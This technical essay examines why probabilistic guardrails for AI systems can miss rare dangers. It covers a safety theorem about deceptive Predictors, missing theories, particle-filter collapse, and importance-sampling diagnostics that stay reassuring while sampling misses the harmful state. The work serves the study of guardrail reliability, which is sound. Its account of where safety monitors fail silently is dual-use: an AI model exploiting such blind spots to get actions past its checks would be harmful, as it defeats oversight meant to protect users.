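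R_shell is expected to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so extreme because the illustration does. If a Predictor has learned to treat one sign of a crisis as harmless, it may approve every reply that ignores that sign. The 10,000 errors would then have a single cause and be about as likely as one error. Nobody can currently calculate R_shell or C_bad. They also note that finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but that failing to find them would not prove it.

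The theorem also covers less than the word "safety" suggests. It is about Predictors that behave as if they had a harmful goal, and it explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Danger is also measured by the ideal posterior and not by the real world, so a hazard that the data do not reveal doesn't count. An operator worried about silent failures needs protection from ignorance too, because the theorem covers mainly deception.

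### When the approximation lacks the harmful theory

In the example with four theories, C could be true when the system has found only A and B, whose posteriors then become two-thirds and one-third. The average chance of harm is now 1.3%, and the maximum is 2% for any α that keeps both theories. Every guardrail with a 10% limit lets the action through, although the real risk is 50%. Making α smaller does not help, because it can only admit theories that the system has already found. The propositions do not cover this case, even if C had a good prior, because they assume the exact posterior and not one computed from a shortened list of theories.

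Bengio and colleagues describe how training can leave a theory out. They compare it to a blind person searching a landscape for every mountain with only an altimeter, where each spot is a theory and its height is the theory's probability. Patterns in the terrain can suggest where to look, but there is no guarantee of finding every mountain without visiting every spot. A system that represents its beliefs as samples can also lose a theory it once had. Their remedy is to give the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate. This would prevent it from missing a danger because it overlooked a theory scientists had already proposed, but it could still overlook a new theory.

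The 2026 design has a similar weak point. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over background statements z that a second network, the Explainer, proposes. The averaging relies on the law of total probability:

P(H) = Σ_z P(z) · P(H | z).

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. There is a 5% chance that the backup is broken, in which case deletion causes harm 90% of the time. Otherwise it causes harm 0.1% of the time, so the total risk is 4.6%. If every scenario the Explainer proposes has a working backup, the estimate is 0.1%, which passes a 1% limit even with the 0.4-point margin from the earlier example. The margin does not help because this query is one of the few that the error bound excludes.

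Comparing the direct answer with the average might reveal some of these omissions, because the two should agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier language models, which can break even simpler rules of probability, are consistent in this way without special training. If the two answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. A Predictor that has never learned that backups can fail will give 0.1% both ways.

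A more promising idea, suggested by Bengio and colleagues in a 2024 paper, is to search deliberately for partial explanations of how an action could go wrong, much as a careful person imagines what might happen before taking a risk. This search could find the broken backup even if it is improbable, while sampling theories in proportion to their probability will often miss it. But the search would have to run while the system is in use, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

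## How a particle filter becomes certain of a wrong answer

When a system has too many hypotheses to calculate a posterior exactly, it can work with a sample of them. The particle filter is the standard way to do this when new readings keep arriving, and engineers use it to track objects, locate robots and model epidemics. It is a useful example for guardrail designers because mathematicians have worked out in detail how it fails. The sample can shrink to a single hypothesis while the evidence still supports several, and a guardrail that calculates confidence from the sample will then put it at 100%.

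### Locating a robot in a building

Suppose a robot has a map of a building but not its own position in it. It could divide the map into cells and keep a probability for each one. But Gupta (2025) explains in *Autonomous Robotics*, a university course, that using K bins for each of two coordinates and the heading makes K³ cells, most of which have almost no probability. With 100 bins each, that is a million cells.

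A particle filter keeps a list of guesses instead. Each particle is one complete guess (a position and a heading) and carries a weight. The program starts by scattering N particles over the map with equal weights, and then repeats three steps:

1. **Move.** Shift every particle according to the robot's last command, plus some random error, because wheels slip.
2. **Weight.** For each particle, calculate how probable the latest sensor reading would be if the robot were really there. Multiply the particle's weight by that probability, then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
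3. **Resample.** Draw N new particles from the old ones, with replacement, picking each with a probability equal to its weight. Give every new particle a weight of 1/N.

In symbols, the weight of particle i at time t is

wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ ∝ wₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ · p(yₜ | xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾) · p(xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ | xₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / q(xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ | xₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾, yₜ),

where x is the particle's position, y the sensor reading, and q the proposal, the distribution from which the program draws new positions. In the simplest version, which Dhayalkar (2025) derives in *Particle Filter Made Simple*, the program draws them from the motion model. The last two factors then cancel, and the update is just the old weight times the probability of the reading.

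Gupta works through a case with three particles weighted 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The reading has probabilities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.08 under them, and multiplying each by its particle's weight gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing these products by their sum gives new weights of 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25.

That division discards the overall size of the probabilities. If all three had been a million times smaller, the final weights would be the same. The weights only compare the particles with each other, so a particle can get a high weight even if it is a poor match, as long as the others are worse.

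### A case with five particles

The share of the weight in an area serves as the probability that the robot is there. Suppose a guardrail lets the robot drive at full speed only if at least 95% of the weight lies within one metre of a single spot. The robot is in a long corridor, and the filter has five particles:

| Position | Weight | Average number of copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.90 | 4.50 |
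| 2 m | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 18 m | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 26 m | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 34 m | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The usual measure of the sample's health is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ (wᵢ)².

The ESS equals N when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here the squared weights add up to 0.813, so the ESS of the five particles is about 1.2.

The program now resamples. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five new particles are copies of the one at 10 m, and a 33% chance that four of them are. On average, about 1.5 distinct positions remain. But each new particle has a weight of 0.2, so the ESS is 5, the highest possible value. The formula uses only the weights, so it counts copies as separate particles.

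Resampling can also change the guardrail's decision. Before resampling, 90% of the weight was at 10 m, and the guardrail would have held the robot back. After resampling, there is a 59% chance that all of the weight is at 10 m, in which case the guardrail would let the robot proceed. The standard deviation of the particles' positions, another measure of uncertainty, would then fall from 3.9 m to zero. The robot took no sensor reading in between, so the extra certainty would come entirely from the random draw.

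Averaged over many runs, resampling would preserve the 2% share of the position at 26 m, but in about 90% of runs that position gets no copies. If the robot is at 26 m, later readings can't correct the mistake, because they only change the weights of particles that still exist. The random error in the next move can't put a particle back at 26 m either, because it spreads the copies near 10 m by perhaps a few centimetres.

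Computing the confidence score before resampling would avoid the sudden jump in this example, but it would not help at the next step, because that step starts from the copies.

### How the cure for weight collapse causes impoverishment

Before resampling, the five particles had weight collapse, meaning that one particle had nearly all the weight even though their positions varied. Afterwards they had sample impoverishment, with equal weights but few distinct positions. *Fight sample degeneracy and impoverishment in particle filters* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2013) describes particles as too widely spread in weight collapse and too concentrated in impoverishment. Resampling turns weight collapse into impoverishment, and the worse the collapse, the worse the impoverishment that follows.

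Without resampling, the program would soon use nearly all its computation on particles whose weights are too small to affect the estimate. If one particle predicts each reading twice as well as another, its weight is about a million times greater after 20 readings.

#### Certainty without any evidence

Impoverishment can happen even when the weights are equal. In another of Gupta's examples, half the particles are in one room and half in another, the robot stands still, and the sensor is off, so there is no evidence for either room. If the program resamples at every step anyway, all the particles end up in the same room.

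Each new particle comes from either room with a probability of one half, so the split changes by chance. Gupta gives a 31% chance of keeping an even split after one draw, which is the figure for six particles. The split keeps drifting until one room is empty, and that room stays empty because it has no particles to copy. For N particles, this takes about 1.4 · N steps on average. A robot with 1,000 particles that resamples ten times a second would have no particles left in one of the rooms after two or three minutes.

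By then the filter gives one room a probability of 100%, and half the time it is the wrong room. Using more particles delays this but does not prevent it. The variance of the positions also shrinks, because each resampling of N particles multiplies it by 1 − 1/N on average, whatever the sensors record.

#### Losing the dangerous hypothesis

Improbable hypotheses disappear first, which matters for a guardrail meant to catch rare dangers. In the earlier example of a harm estimate, theory D had a posterior of 2%, and the proposed action had a 90% chance of causing harm under it. In a sample of 50 particles, about one would represent theory D. The chance that a single resampling drops it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Once D is dropped, even a guardrail that uses the most cautious theory in its sample would leave it out.

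### Path degeneracy over long runs

A particle's path is the series of positions it and its ancestors have occupied. *Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Lindsten, 2025), a set of lecture slides, shows these paths for a filter with 30 particles that follows a randomly wandering point for 25 steps. At step 25, the particles are in a range of positions, but all 30 descend from one particle at step 6, so their paths are identical up to that step.

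The filter's estimate of where the point was at step 3, given all 25 readings, is an average over 30 particles that all have the same value for that step. The estimate therefore rests on a single guess and has no spread. Lindsten notes that with repeated resampling this is bound to happen for any past step, because all the surviving particles eventually descend from one particle at that step.

This problem may never affect a robot that only needs its current position, because each move adds new variety to the particles. It is more serious for facts that do not change, such as which of two buildings the robot is in. Each particle carries such a fact unchanged from the start, so the fact behaves like the position at step 0. After enough resampling, all the particles have the same value for it, whether or not the evidence was enough to determine the right one. The theories in a harm estimate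 are also fixed, so a basic particle filter would be a poor way to keep several of them under consideration.

### Why the largest weight approaches one in high dimensions

In problems with many unknowns, a particle filter can fail in a single update, whereas the earlier failures built up over many steps or came from a very small sample. Weather models have around 10⁷ dimensions, according to *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2013), and filters on such systems can put nearly all the weight on one particle after the first set of observations.

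Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, analysed that single update. The program draws n particles from the prior, compares each with d new readings, and calculates the weights. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the errors in the readings are independent, the logarithm of a particle's weight is a sum of d terms, one for each reading, plus a constant. With many terms and none of them dominant, the sum varies between particles approximately like a normal distribution. Call its variance τ². This is the variance of the log-likelihood, and it usually grows with d.
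2. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. It beats the second best by only about 1/√(2 log n) standard deviations.
3. One standard deviation is τ, so the best particle leads the next by about τ/√(2 log n) on the log scale. The actual weights differ by the exponential of that.

A modest lead on the log scale is therefore an enormous lead in weight. The result, in the form that Slivinski and Snyder give in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, is

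E(1/w_max) − 1 ≈ √(2 log n) / τ,

where w_max is the largest weight. As the right-hand side approaches zero, the largest weight approaches one. The approximation requires n and d to be large, and τ to be large compared with √(log n).

#### What the formula implies for 200 dimensions

Suppose each of 200 quantities has a prior variance of 1, and the robot measures each one with an error variance of 1. Each quantity then adds 2.5 to τ², so τ² is 500 and τ is about 22.4. With 1,000 particles, the right-hand side is 3.7/22.4, or 0.17, so the largest weight is typically about 0.86. With a million particles, it is still about 0.81.

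To hold the right-hand side at some value c, the filter needs

n ≈ exp(c² · τ² / 2).

The number of particles therefore grows exponentially with τ². If 1,000 particles are enough for a problem of this kind, a problem with twice as many dimensions needs a million, and one with four times as many needs 10¹². For the example with 200 dimensions, *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) puts the requirement at 10¹¹ or more.

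In this example, the readings are typically more than 10⁵⁰ times less likely under the best of the 1,000 particles than under the true state. That particle's weight of 0.86 looks like 86% confidence in one hypothesis, but it is that high only because the other 999 particles fit even worse. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the information about how badly they all fit.

#### What the theorems require

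Bengtsson and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models with independent, identically distributed components, the largest weight tends to one if log n grows more slowly than the cube root of d. They also argued that when both the prior and the errors are normal, collapse occurs whenever log n grows more slowly than d. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, then proved nearly the same result, with an extra factor of log d.

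Conversely, in the normal case, the filter's estimates converge to the correct ones if log n grows faster than d. The exponential requirement is therefore close to the real boundary in this case, and not just a weakness of the proofs.

Bengtsson and colleagues also ran simulations in which the number of particles grew as d to the power of 2.5, where d is the dimension. They used 316 particles for 10 dimensions, 17,676 for 50 and 100,000 for 100, with 400 runs of each. The largest weight still moved towards one, so polynomial growth in the number of particles was not enough.

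Other researchers had suggested modelling the sensor errors with a Cauchy distribution, which allows for occasional huge errors and so penalises a poor match less. This slowed the collapse but did not stop it, even with 3.2 million particles in 400 dimensions.

#### Dimensions that count

The number of variables can be a misleading guide to the risk. Let λⱼ² be the prior variance along direction j, divided by the variance of the sensor error. For linear models with normal errors, the average value of τ² is

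Σⱼ λⱼ² · (1 + (3/2) · λⱼ²).

A direction in which the prior already leaves little doubt adds almost nothing to the sum of the λⱼ², which Bickel and colleagues call the effective dimension. They show that if this sum stays finite, the weights do not collapse, no matter how many variables there are. If λⱼ² is 1/j, the sum grows without limit, but τ² grows only like log d, so the number of particles has to grow as a power of d instead of exponentially.

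This formula also implies that better sensors make collapse more likely. Halving the typical sensor error in the 200-dimensional example raises λⱼ² from 1 to 4, so each dimension adds 28 to τ² instead of 2.5. The readings contain more information, but fewer of the randomly drawn particles come close to matching them.

An engineer can estimate τ² before building the filter. Slivinski and Snyder propose taking the necessary statistics from an ensemble Kalman filter, a simpler method that shifts its sample towards the readings instead of reweighting it. In their tests on a small simulated weather-like system, the formula was still useful even though the system was nonlinear.

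### Remedies inside the filter and what they cost

Van Leeuwen's 2009 review, *Particle Filtering in Geophysical Systems*, concluded that the basic filter does not work in high-dimensional systems but that several variants showed potential. Some of the remedies below address impoverishment and others address collapse. Most need extra computation, and Li and colleagues warn that this can cancel the benefit in real use, where the program has to finish before the next reading arrives.

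#### Resampling less often, or more evenly

The simplest change is to resample only when the ESS falls below a limit, often N/2. In the two-room example, the weights stay equal, so the ESS stays at N and the program never resamples. The drawback of resampling less often is that the program keeps computing with some particles that have very little weight.

Low-variance resampling helps when the program does have to resample. It lays the particles end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its weight, then uses one random number to set a starting point and picks particles at equal intervals from there. Every particle is kept if the weights are equal, but the method helps much less when they are uneven. In the five-particle case, it would reduce the chance of ending up with five copies of one particle only from 59% to 50%.

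#### Adding noise

After resampling, the program can shift each copy by a small random amount, a step called roughening or jittering. The copies become distinct again, but the shifts contain no information about where the robot is. They also add variance to the posterior, making the estimate less precise.

For a guardrail, this makes the spread of the particles hard to interpret. If all five copies are at 10 m and the designer has chosen shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the spread will be about 0.5 m because of the designer's setting, not the evidence. There will still be no particle near 26 m. Another option is to scatter some new particles over the whole map after a surprising reading, which checks the filter from outside the sample.

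#### Markov chain moves

A more careful way to separate the copies is to propose a random shift for each one and accept it with probability

min(1, p(x′) / p(x)),

where x is the current position, x′ the proposed one, and p the posterior density up to a constant. Shifts to more probable positions always go through, and shifts to less probable ones sometimes do. Unlike plain jitter, this rule leaves the correct posterior unchanged.

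Each proposal requires another calculation of how well a position fits the data. Small shifts also rarely cross a region of low probability. If all the particles are in one room, a particle would have to pass through the wall to reach the other room, and the rule would reject every position inside the wall. Large shifts could cross the wall, but most would land somewhere implausible, and the rule would reject those too.

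#### Better proposals

The basic filter moves its particles before it uses the new reading. A filter can instead use the reading to choose where the particles go. The "optimal" proposal draws each particle's new position from p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, yₜ), which depends on both the old position and the new reading.

Snyder's *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems* compares the basic particle filter with the optimal proposal in a simple linear system. With 1,000 particles in 160 dimensions, the largest weight was often close to one under the basic filter, and less often under the optimal proposal. When random movement supplied half the prior variance, the optimal proposal cut the variance τ² to a fifth of its value under the basic filter. With that reduction, a problem that needed 10¹⁰ particles under the basic filter would need about 100.

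The number of particles required still grows exponentially, but with a smaller exponent. Snyder expects the method to help in systems with tens or hundreds of dimensions but not to solve the problem for very large ones. Drawing particles from this proposal is also difficult unless the equations are simple, and the proposal has no advantage when the system moves without randomness. Slivinski and Snyder add that no other filter that draws its particles one step at a time in this way can have less uneven weights, so other proposals of the same kind will not remove the limit.

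#### Tempering

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, so that each reading changes the weights less. With α = 0.1, τ² falls by a factor of 100, and the 200-dimensional example has the same τ² as a two-dimensional one. But the program now treats ten readings as one, so the result is underconfident. Gupta recommends mild tempering when the sensor model is overconfident, in which case the correction may be about right.

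Bickel and colleagues point out that a fixed α doesn't prevent collapse as the dimension grows, because τ still grows with the dimension. The alternative is to start with a small α and raise it to 1 in stages, adjusting the particles at each stage. This is meant to reach the correct posterior, but every stage requires more computation, and they conjectured that truly high-dimensional systems would need too many stages to be practical.

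#### Localisation

The weather in Lisbon has little to do with the weather in Oslo at the same moment. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* proposes building local filters that use the way correlations weaken with distance. If the 200-dimensional example splits into 100 independent pairs of dimensions, and the program weights and resamples each pair separately, τ² is only 5 for each pair.

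Resampling the parts separately introduces errors wherever they affect each other. It can join the western half of one particle to the eastern half of another, so a storm that crosses the boundary may appear on only one side. The method also doesn't work if every reading depends on every unknown, because the problem then can't be divided into parts.

#### Protecting chosen particles

In *The Lifebelt Particle Filter for robust estimation from low-valued count data*, Corbella, McKinley and colleagues (2022) keep one or a few particles out of the random resampling. They modelled deaths and recoveries among hospital patients in an epidemic. When counts are small, every ordinary particle can be impossible, for example because it has fewer patients in hospital than the recorded number of deaths there. All the weights are then zero and the calculation stops.

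That failure is at least obvious, unlike a sample that has settled on one wrong position. The "lifebelt" particles prevent it because the program constructs them to be compatible with the data, but someone has to know in advance how to do that. A guardrail designer could likewise keep a dangerous hypothesis in the sample when its probability is low, but only if they had already thought of it.

### When particle filters remain stable

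The collapse theorems do not apply to the robot in the building, which has only three unknowns. *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* makes the same point about most classical tracking problems. With enough particles and sensible resampling, filters work well on problems of this size, and their estimates converge to the true posterior as the number of particles goes to infinity.

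Errors also need not build up over time. Many systems are stable, meaning that the starting guess gradually stops mattering as random movement mixes the possible positions and new readings outweigh old ones. An unlucky resampling then does only temporary damage, because later particles can move back to where the lost ones would have been. A robot can recover this way if it drives along corridors and passes distinctive doors, but not if it stands still between two identical rooms. A filter that has to identify a fixed fact cannot recover either, because no movement will bring back a value that the sample has lost.

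Stability limits the filter's typical error at any one moment, but it doesn't guarantee that the error stays small for a whole run. With a fixed number of particles, each step has some small chance of an unusually bad draw, so a filter that runs for long enough will almost certainly be far from the true posterior at some point. A guardrail that uses the filter at every step will rely on it then too.

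## Why diagnostics computed from the samples can miss the error

An operator might check a sample for problems before relying on the confidence score computed from it. The standard checks use only the hypotheses the program sampled and their weights, so a hypothesis it never sampled can't affect them. Mathematicians have studied this problem most closely for importance sampling, the method used to compute the weights in a particle filter.

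### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates probabilities under one distribution, the target, using samples from another, the proposal. It is useful when the target is hard to sample from directly, as a posterior usually is. The program gives each sample x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p is its probability under the target and q its probability under the proposal.

Suppose someone wants to know how often a loaded die lands on six, but can only roll a fair one. The loaded die gives a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. A six therefore gets a weight of 0.5 / (1/6) = 3, and every other face gets 0.1 / (1/6) = 0.6. If 600 rolls of the fair die include 100 sixes, the sixes have a total weight of 300, and so do the other 500 rolls.

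The plain estimate divides the weight of the sixes by the number of rolls, which gives 300/600, or 50%. The self-normalised estimate divides the weight of the sixes by the total weight, which gives the same answer here. A guardrail usually needs the self-normalised version because it can compute the posterior only up to an unknown constant, and dividing by the total weight cancels that constant.

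### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that the answer depends mainly on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the target is from the proposal:

L = Σₓ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)).

L is the average log-weight of a sample drawn from the target. By their Theorem 1.1, the program needs about e^L samples from the proposal. The plain estimate is usually accurate with many more samples than that, but with many fewer, even its estimate of the total probability, which should be 1, is usually too low. The result requires the log-weight to stay fairly close to its average under the target, which is common in large systems.

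For one roll of the die, L is 0.29 and e^L is about 1.3. For 100 rolls, L is 29.4 and e^L is about 6 × 10¹². This is the same exponential growth that makes particle filters collapse. If the log-weights follow a normal distribution with variance τ², then L = τ²/2, and e^L matches the earlier formula for avoiding collapse when c = 1.

More precisely, with e^(L+t) samples, the average error for a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most

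e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > L + t/2),

where P is the probability under the target. This bound is loose. Even if the second term is zero, getting the first below 5% takes about 160,000 times e^L samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) also notes that the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. But it can still apply when the variance of the estimate is infinite, and a variance-based bound then gives no information at all.

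#### An estimate of exactly 100%

Theorem 1.2 covers the self-normalised estimate and implies that it can need far more samples than a program draws. Suppose a program draws a million samples for a situation that depends on 100 independent quantities, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each quantity has a mean of 0 under the proposal and 1 under the target. L is then 50, so the program needs about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

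Suppose also that an action is safe only if the average of the 100 quantities is below 0.82. Under the target, that average is close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the action has a 3.6% chance of being safe. Under the proposal, the average is close to 0, and 0.82 is more than eight standard deviations away, so all million samples almost certainly have averages below 0.82. All the weight is then on hypotheses in which the action is safe, and the self-normalised estimate of the probability that it is safe is exactly 100%. By the theorem, the chance of any other result is below one in 70 million.

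In general, with e^(L−t) samples, the estimated probability that log w ≤ L − t/2 is exactly 1, except with probability at most e^(−t/2). Under the proposal, samples with weight above a have total probability at most 1/a, because otherwise their probability under the target would exceed 1. If a = e^(L−t/2), the expected number of such samples is therefore at most e^(L−t) / e^(L−t/2) = e^(−t/2).

A check on the weights would catch this failure. By the collapse formula, the largest weight would typically be about two-thirds of the total, and the effective sample size (ESS) would be about 2 out of a million. Failures that pass this check are more dangerous.

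#### Rare events need their own sample size

If the true chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.01 percentage points but useless to a guardrail that must keep harm below 1 in 100,000. Theorem 1.3 therefore deals with relative error. The required sample size is e^(L_A), where L_A is the divergence between the proposal and the target restricted to the rare event A.

This requirement holds even when the proposal and the target are identical. In that case, e^(L_A) is one divided by the probability of the event, or 10,000 here. A set of 1,000 samples would contain no harmful case 90% of the time, yet all the weights would be equal and the ESS would be 1,000.

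Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) give a similar example in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. They use the same normal distribution as proposal and target, and estimate the probability of increasingly extreme values. The ESS stays at its maximum while the relative error grows without limit.

### A small variance does not show convergence

An operator can rarely calculate L, because that requires knowing the target well. A common alternative is to estimate the variance of the result from the sampled weights and stop sampling when the estimated variance falls below some tolerance ε. For the plain estimate, Chatterjee and Diaconis's Theorem 2.1 shows that every ε has a sample size at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. That sample size depends only on ε, not on the target or proposal. Some problems need far more samples than that, so passing the check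 can't show that the estimate has converged.

The theorem has little direct practical force. It guarantees only that this sample size is at most

ε^(−2) · 2^(1 + ε^(−3)),

which is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not know whether anyone could bring that figure down to something reasonable. Software also tends to use self-normalised versions of the variance, and they had no proof that those fail in the same way.

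Their coin-toss example is more practical. The proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The program estimates the total probability, so the right answer is 1. As the sample grew from one to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

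A set of 1,000 samples will usually include no result above 66 heads, although nearly four in five results with the biased coin are above that. The samples that should have most of the weight are therefore missing, which makes both the estimate and its calculated variance too low.

In this example L is 8.2, which suggests that about 3,700 samples are needed, but this is only a rough guide because the log-weights vary so much at this size. A calculation based on the true variance gives about 2.8 million, which is more than necessary. Using the variance estimated from the sample instead would give too few.

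Chatterjee and Diaconis expect similar trouble with any check that is itself an importance sampling estimate. For instance, an estimate of L from the sampled weights tends to be too low when the important samples are missing.

### One harmful state in a million

One of their counterexamples applies directly to guardrails. Suppose the world is in one of a million possible states, and a proposed action causes harm in exactly one of them. Given the evidence, that state has a probability of just over one half, and the other 999,999 share the rest equally. The guardrail samples 1,000 states uniformly at random and weights them by the evidence.

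| | Each safe state | The harmful state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability under the target | 1 in 2,000,000 | Just over 1 in 2 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 500,000.5 |

The chance that all 1,000 samples miss the harmful state is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. If they do, every weight is 0.5, so the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, and the estimated variance is zero. The estimated probability of harm is also zero, so the action passes even though it has a 50% chance of causing harm.

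In the remaining 0.1% of runs, the sample includes the harmful state, which takes 99.9% of the weight. The guardrail blocks the action, and the ESS drops to about 1. The ESS is therefore low only when the sample includes the harmful state. An operator who discarded samples with a low ESS and drew new ones would be discarding the samples that led to the right decision.

Running the guardrail again helps little, because ten independent runs would all miss the harmful state 99% of the time, and in those cases their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

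The plain estimate puts the total probability at 0.5 instead of 1, which shows that half of the probability is missing. But the guardrail can detect this only if it has the exact target probabilities. If it has them only up to a constant factor, it must divide by the total weight, which makes the total 1 even when probability is missing.

The condition of Theorem 1.1 doesn't hold here, because L is about 6.2 and the log-weight is either −0.7 or 13.1, never close to L. Someone who applied the theorem anyway would also be falsely reassured, since e^L is about 500 and 1,000 samples would seem to be plenty. Theorem 1.3, applied to the harmful state, gives the right order of magnitude, a million samples, though even that many would miss the state 37% of the time.

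#### The same failure in trained samplers

A proposal that almost never reaches a state with half the probability is an artificial case, but similar failures occur in practice. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) looks at neural samplers, which are networks trained to generate samples from a target distribution. The target had eight separate clusters in 16 dimensions. Some samplers sampled only two of the clusters and missed 78–87% of the probability, but their ESS was still 91–97% of the number of samples.

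The samples matched the target well within the clusters that these samplers covered, so the weights were nearly equal. A sampler that scattered samples across the improbable regions between clusters would have had uneven weights and a low ESS. The ESS therefore falls when a sampler covers too much but not when it covers too little, even though covering too little is more dangerous for a guardrail.

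### What other checks on the weights add

The ESS is meant to be the number of samples from the target itself that would give an equally precise estimate. Elvira and colleagues trace how the usual formula follows from this definition and find a series of doubtful approximations. One intermediate step gives

ESS ≈ N / (1 + Var(w)),

where Var(w) is the variance of the weights under the proposal. In the million-state example, the true variance is about 250,000, so this formula gives an ESS of 0.004 for 1,000 samples. The final formula replaces the true variance with the variation among the sampled weights, which is zero, and gives 1,000.

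The usual ESS formula also can't fall below 1, however bad the sample is, and it gives the same value whatever question the operator is asking. In tests, it was always too high when the proposal was centred in the wrong place, but sometimes too low when the proposal had the wrong width, so a low ESS doesn't prove failure either.

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being estimated before computing the ESS. For a guardrail, that quantity is the harm. In the million-state example, every product would be zero, so the ESS would be 0/0. The guardrail could defer whenever this happens, but it would then defer every action for which it had sampled no harmful state, including all the safe ones.

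#### The largest weight

A stricter measure is one divided by the largest normalised weight, which Huggins and Roy (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling*, call the ∞-ESS. For the five particles in the corridor, it was 1.1 before resampling. Resampling makes the weights equal, so both this measure and the ordinary ESS rise to their maximum of 5. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) places the two in a single family with a third measure, based on the entropy of the weights. None of the three uses the locations of the samples.

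Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a related check. They divide the largest weight by the sum of the weights, average this ratio over many samples of size n, and accept n as large enough if the average, qₙ, is below a limit such as 0.01. They prove that qₙ must become small if the estimate converges. The converse holds only under extra conditions, but the check worked well in their examples. With the coin tosses, qₙ correctly showed that estimates from small samples had not converged.

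They also tried the statistic on a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to estimate how many paths run across a 10 × 10 grid without crossing themselves. The statistic was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, began to get small at around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000. Exact calculations had already shown that Knuth's estimates were surprisingly accurate.

The paper's own million-state example is a counterexample to this check. The ratio is 0.001 when the sample misses the harmful state and 0.999 when it includes it, so qₙ is about 0.002 and passes the check. An estimate of qₙ from 500 repeated samples would have a 39% chance of including at least one with the harmful state. With one such sample, the average would still be only 0.003, and the operator would have to look at the individual ratios to notice the problem.

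#### Pareto k

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) uses the sampled weights to estimate how likely even larger ones are. The method fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest weights (about 95 in a sample of 1,000). The curve's shape parameter, k, describes how slowly the tail falls off, so a higher k means huge weights are more common. The method also uses the fitted curve to smooth the largest weights, which makes the importance sampling estimate more stable.

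| Estimated k | What it means |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Estimates are very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but errors increase as k approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothed estimates are still useful |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is impractically slow, and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | Not even the mean is finite, and the bias can be large |

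They recommend a warning when k is above 0.7. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published a later version of the method, and the documentation for *pareto smooth*, a software function based on it, gives a lower threshold for smaller samples.

Pareto k improves on the ESS when the weights have a heavy tail, because the sample then usually contains some of that tail. In the million-state example, though, the 95 largest sampled weights are all 0.5, so there is no tail to fit. If the safe states had slightly different weights, the fitted curve would describe those differences, which give no sign of a weight a million times larger. The true variance in this example is also finite, so a high k would misdescribe the problem.

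Vehtari and colleagues also advise computing k for the quantity of interest, h, by multiplying the weights by h. When h can be zero, they multiply by √(1 + h²) instead. If h is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and none of the sampled states is harmful, every multiplier is 1 and k is unchanged.

### A precise estimate of the wrong danger

A sample can also include many harmful cases and still miss the main danger. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, showed that an estimate of a rare event's probability from too few samples behaves like an estimate for only the part of the event that the proposal can reach with that many samples, so it is too low. The estimated relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the estimate) can still be small enough for the operator to stop early.

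In one of their examples, the event can occur in two ways. In a version with numbers, a machine receives 20 independent shocks, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fails if their average is above 1.2 or below −1. The designer considers only the upper limit and simulates shocks with a mean of 1.2, so that about half of the simulated machines fail.

After 10,000 runs, the weighted estimate of the failure probability is about 4 in 100 million, with a standard error of only 2.5%. The true probability is 390 in 100 million, almost 100 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from averages below −1. The simulation would produce an average that low less than once in 10²² runs.

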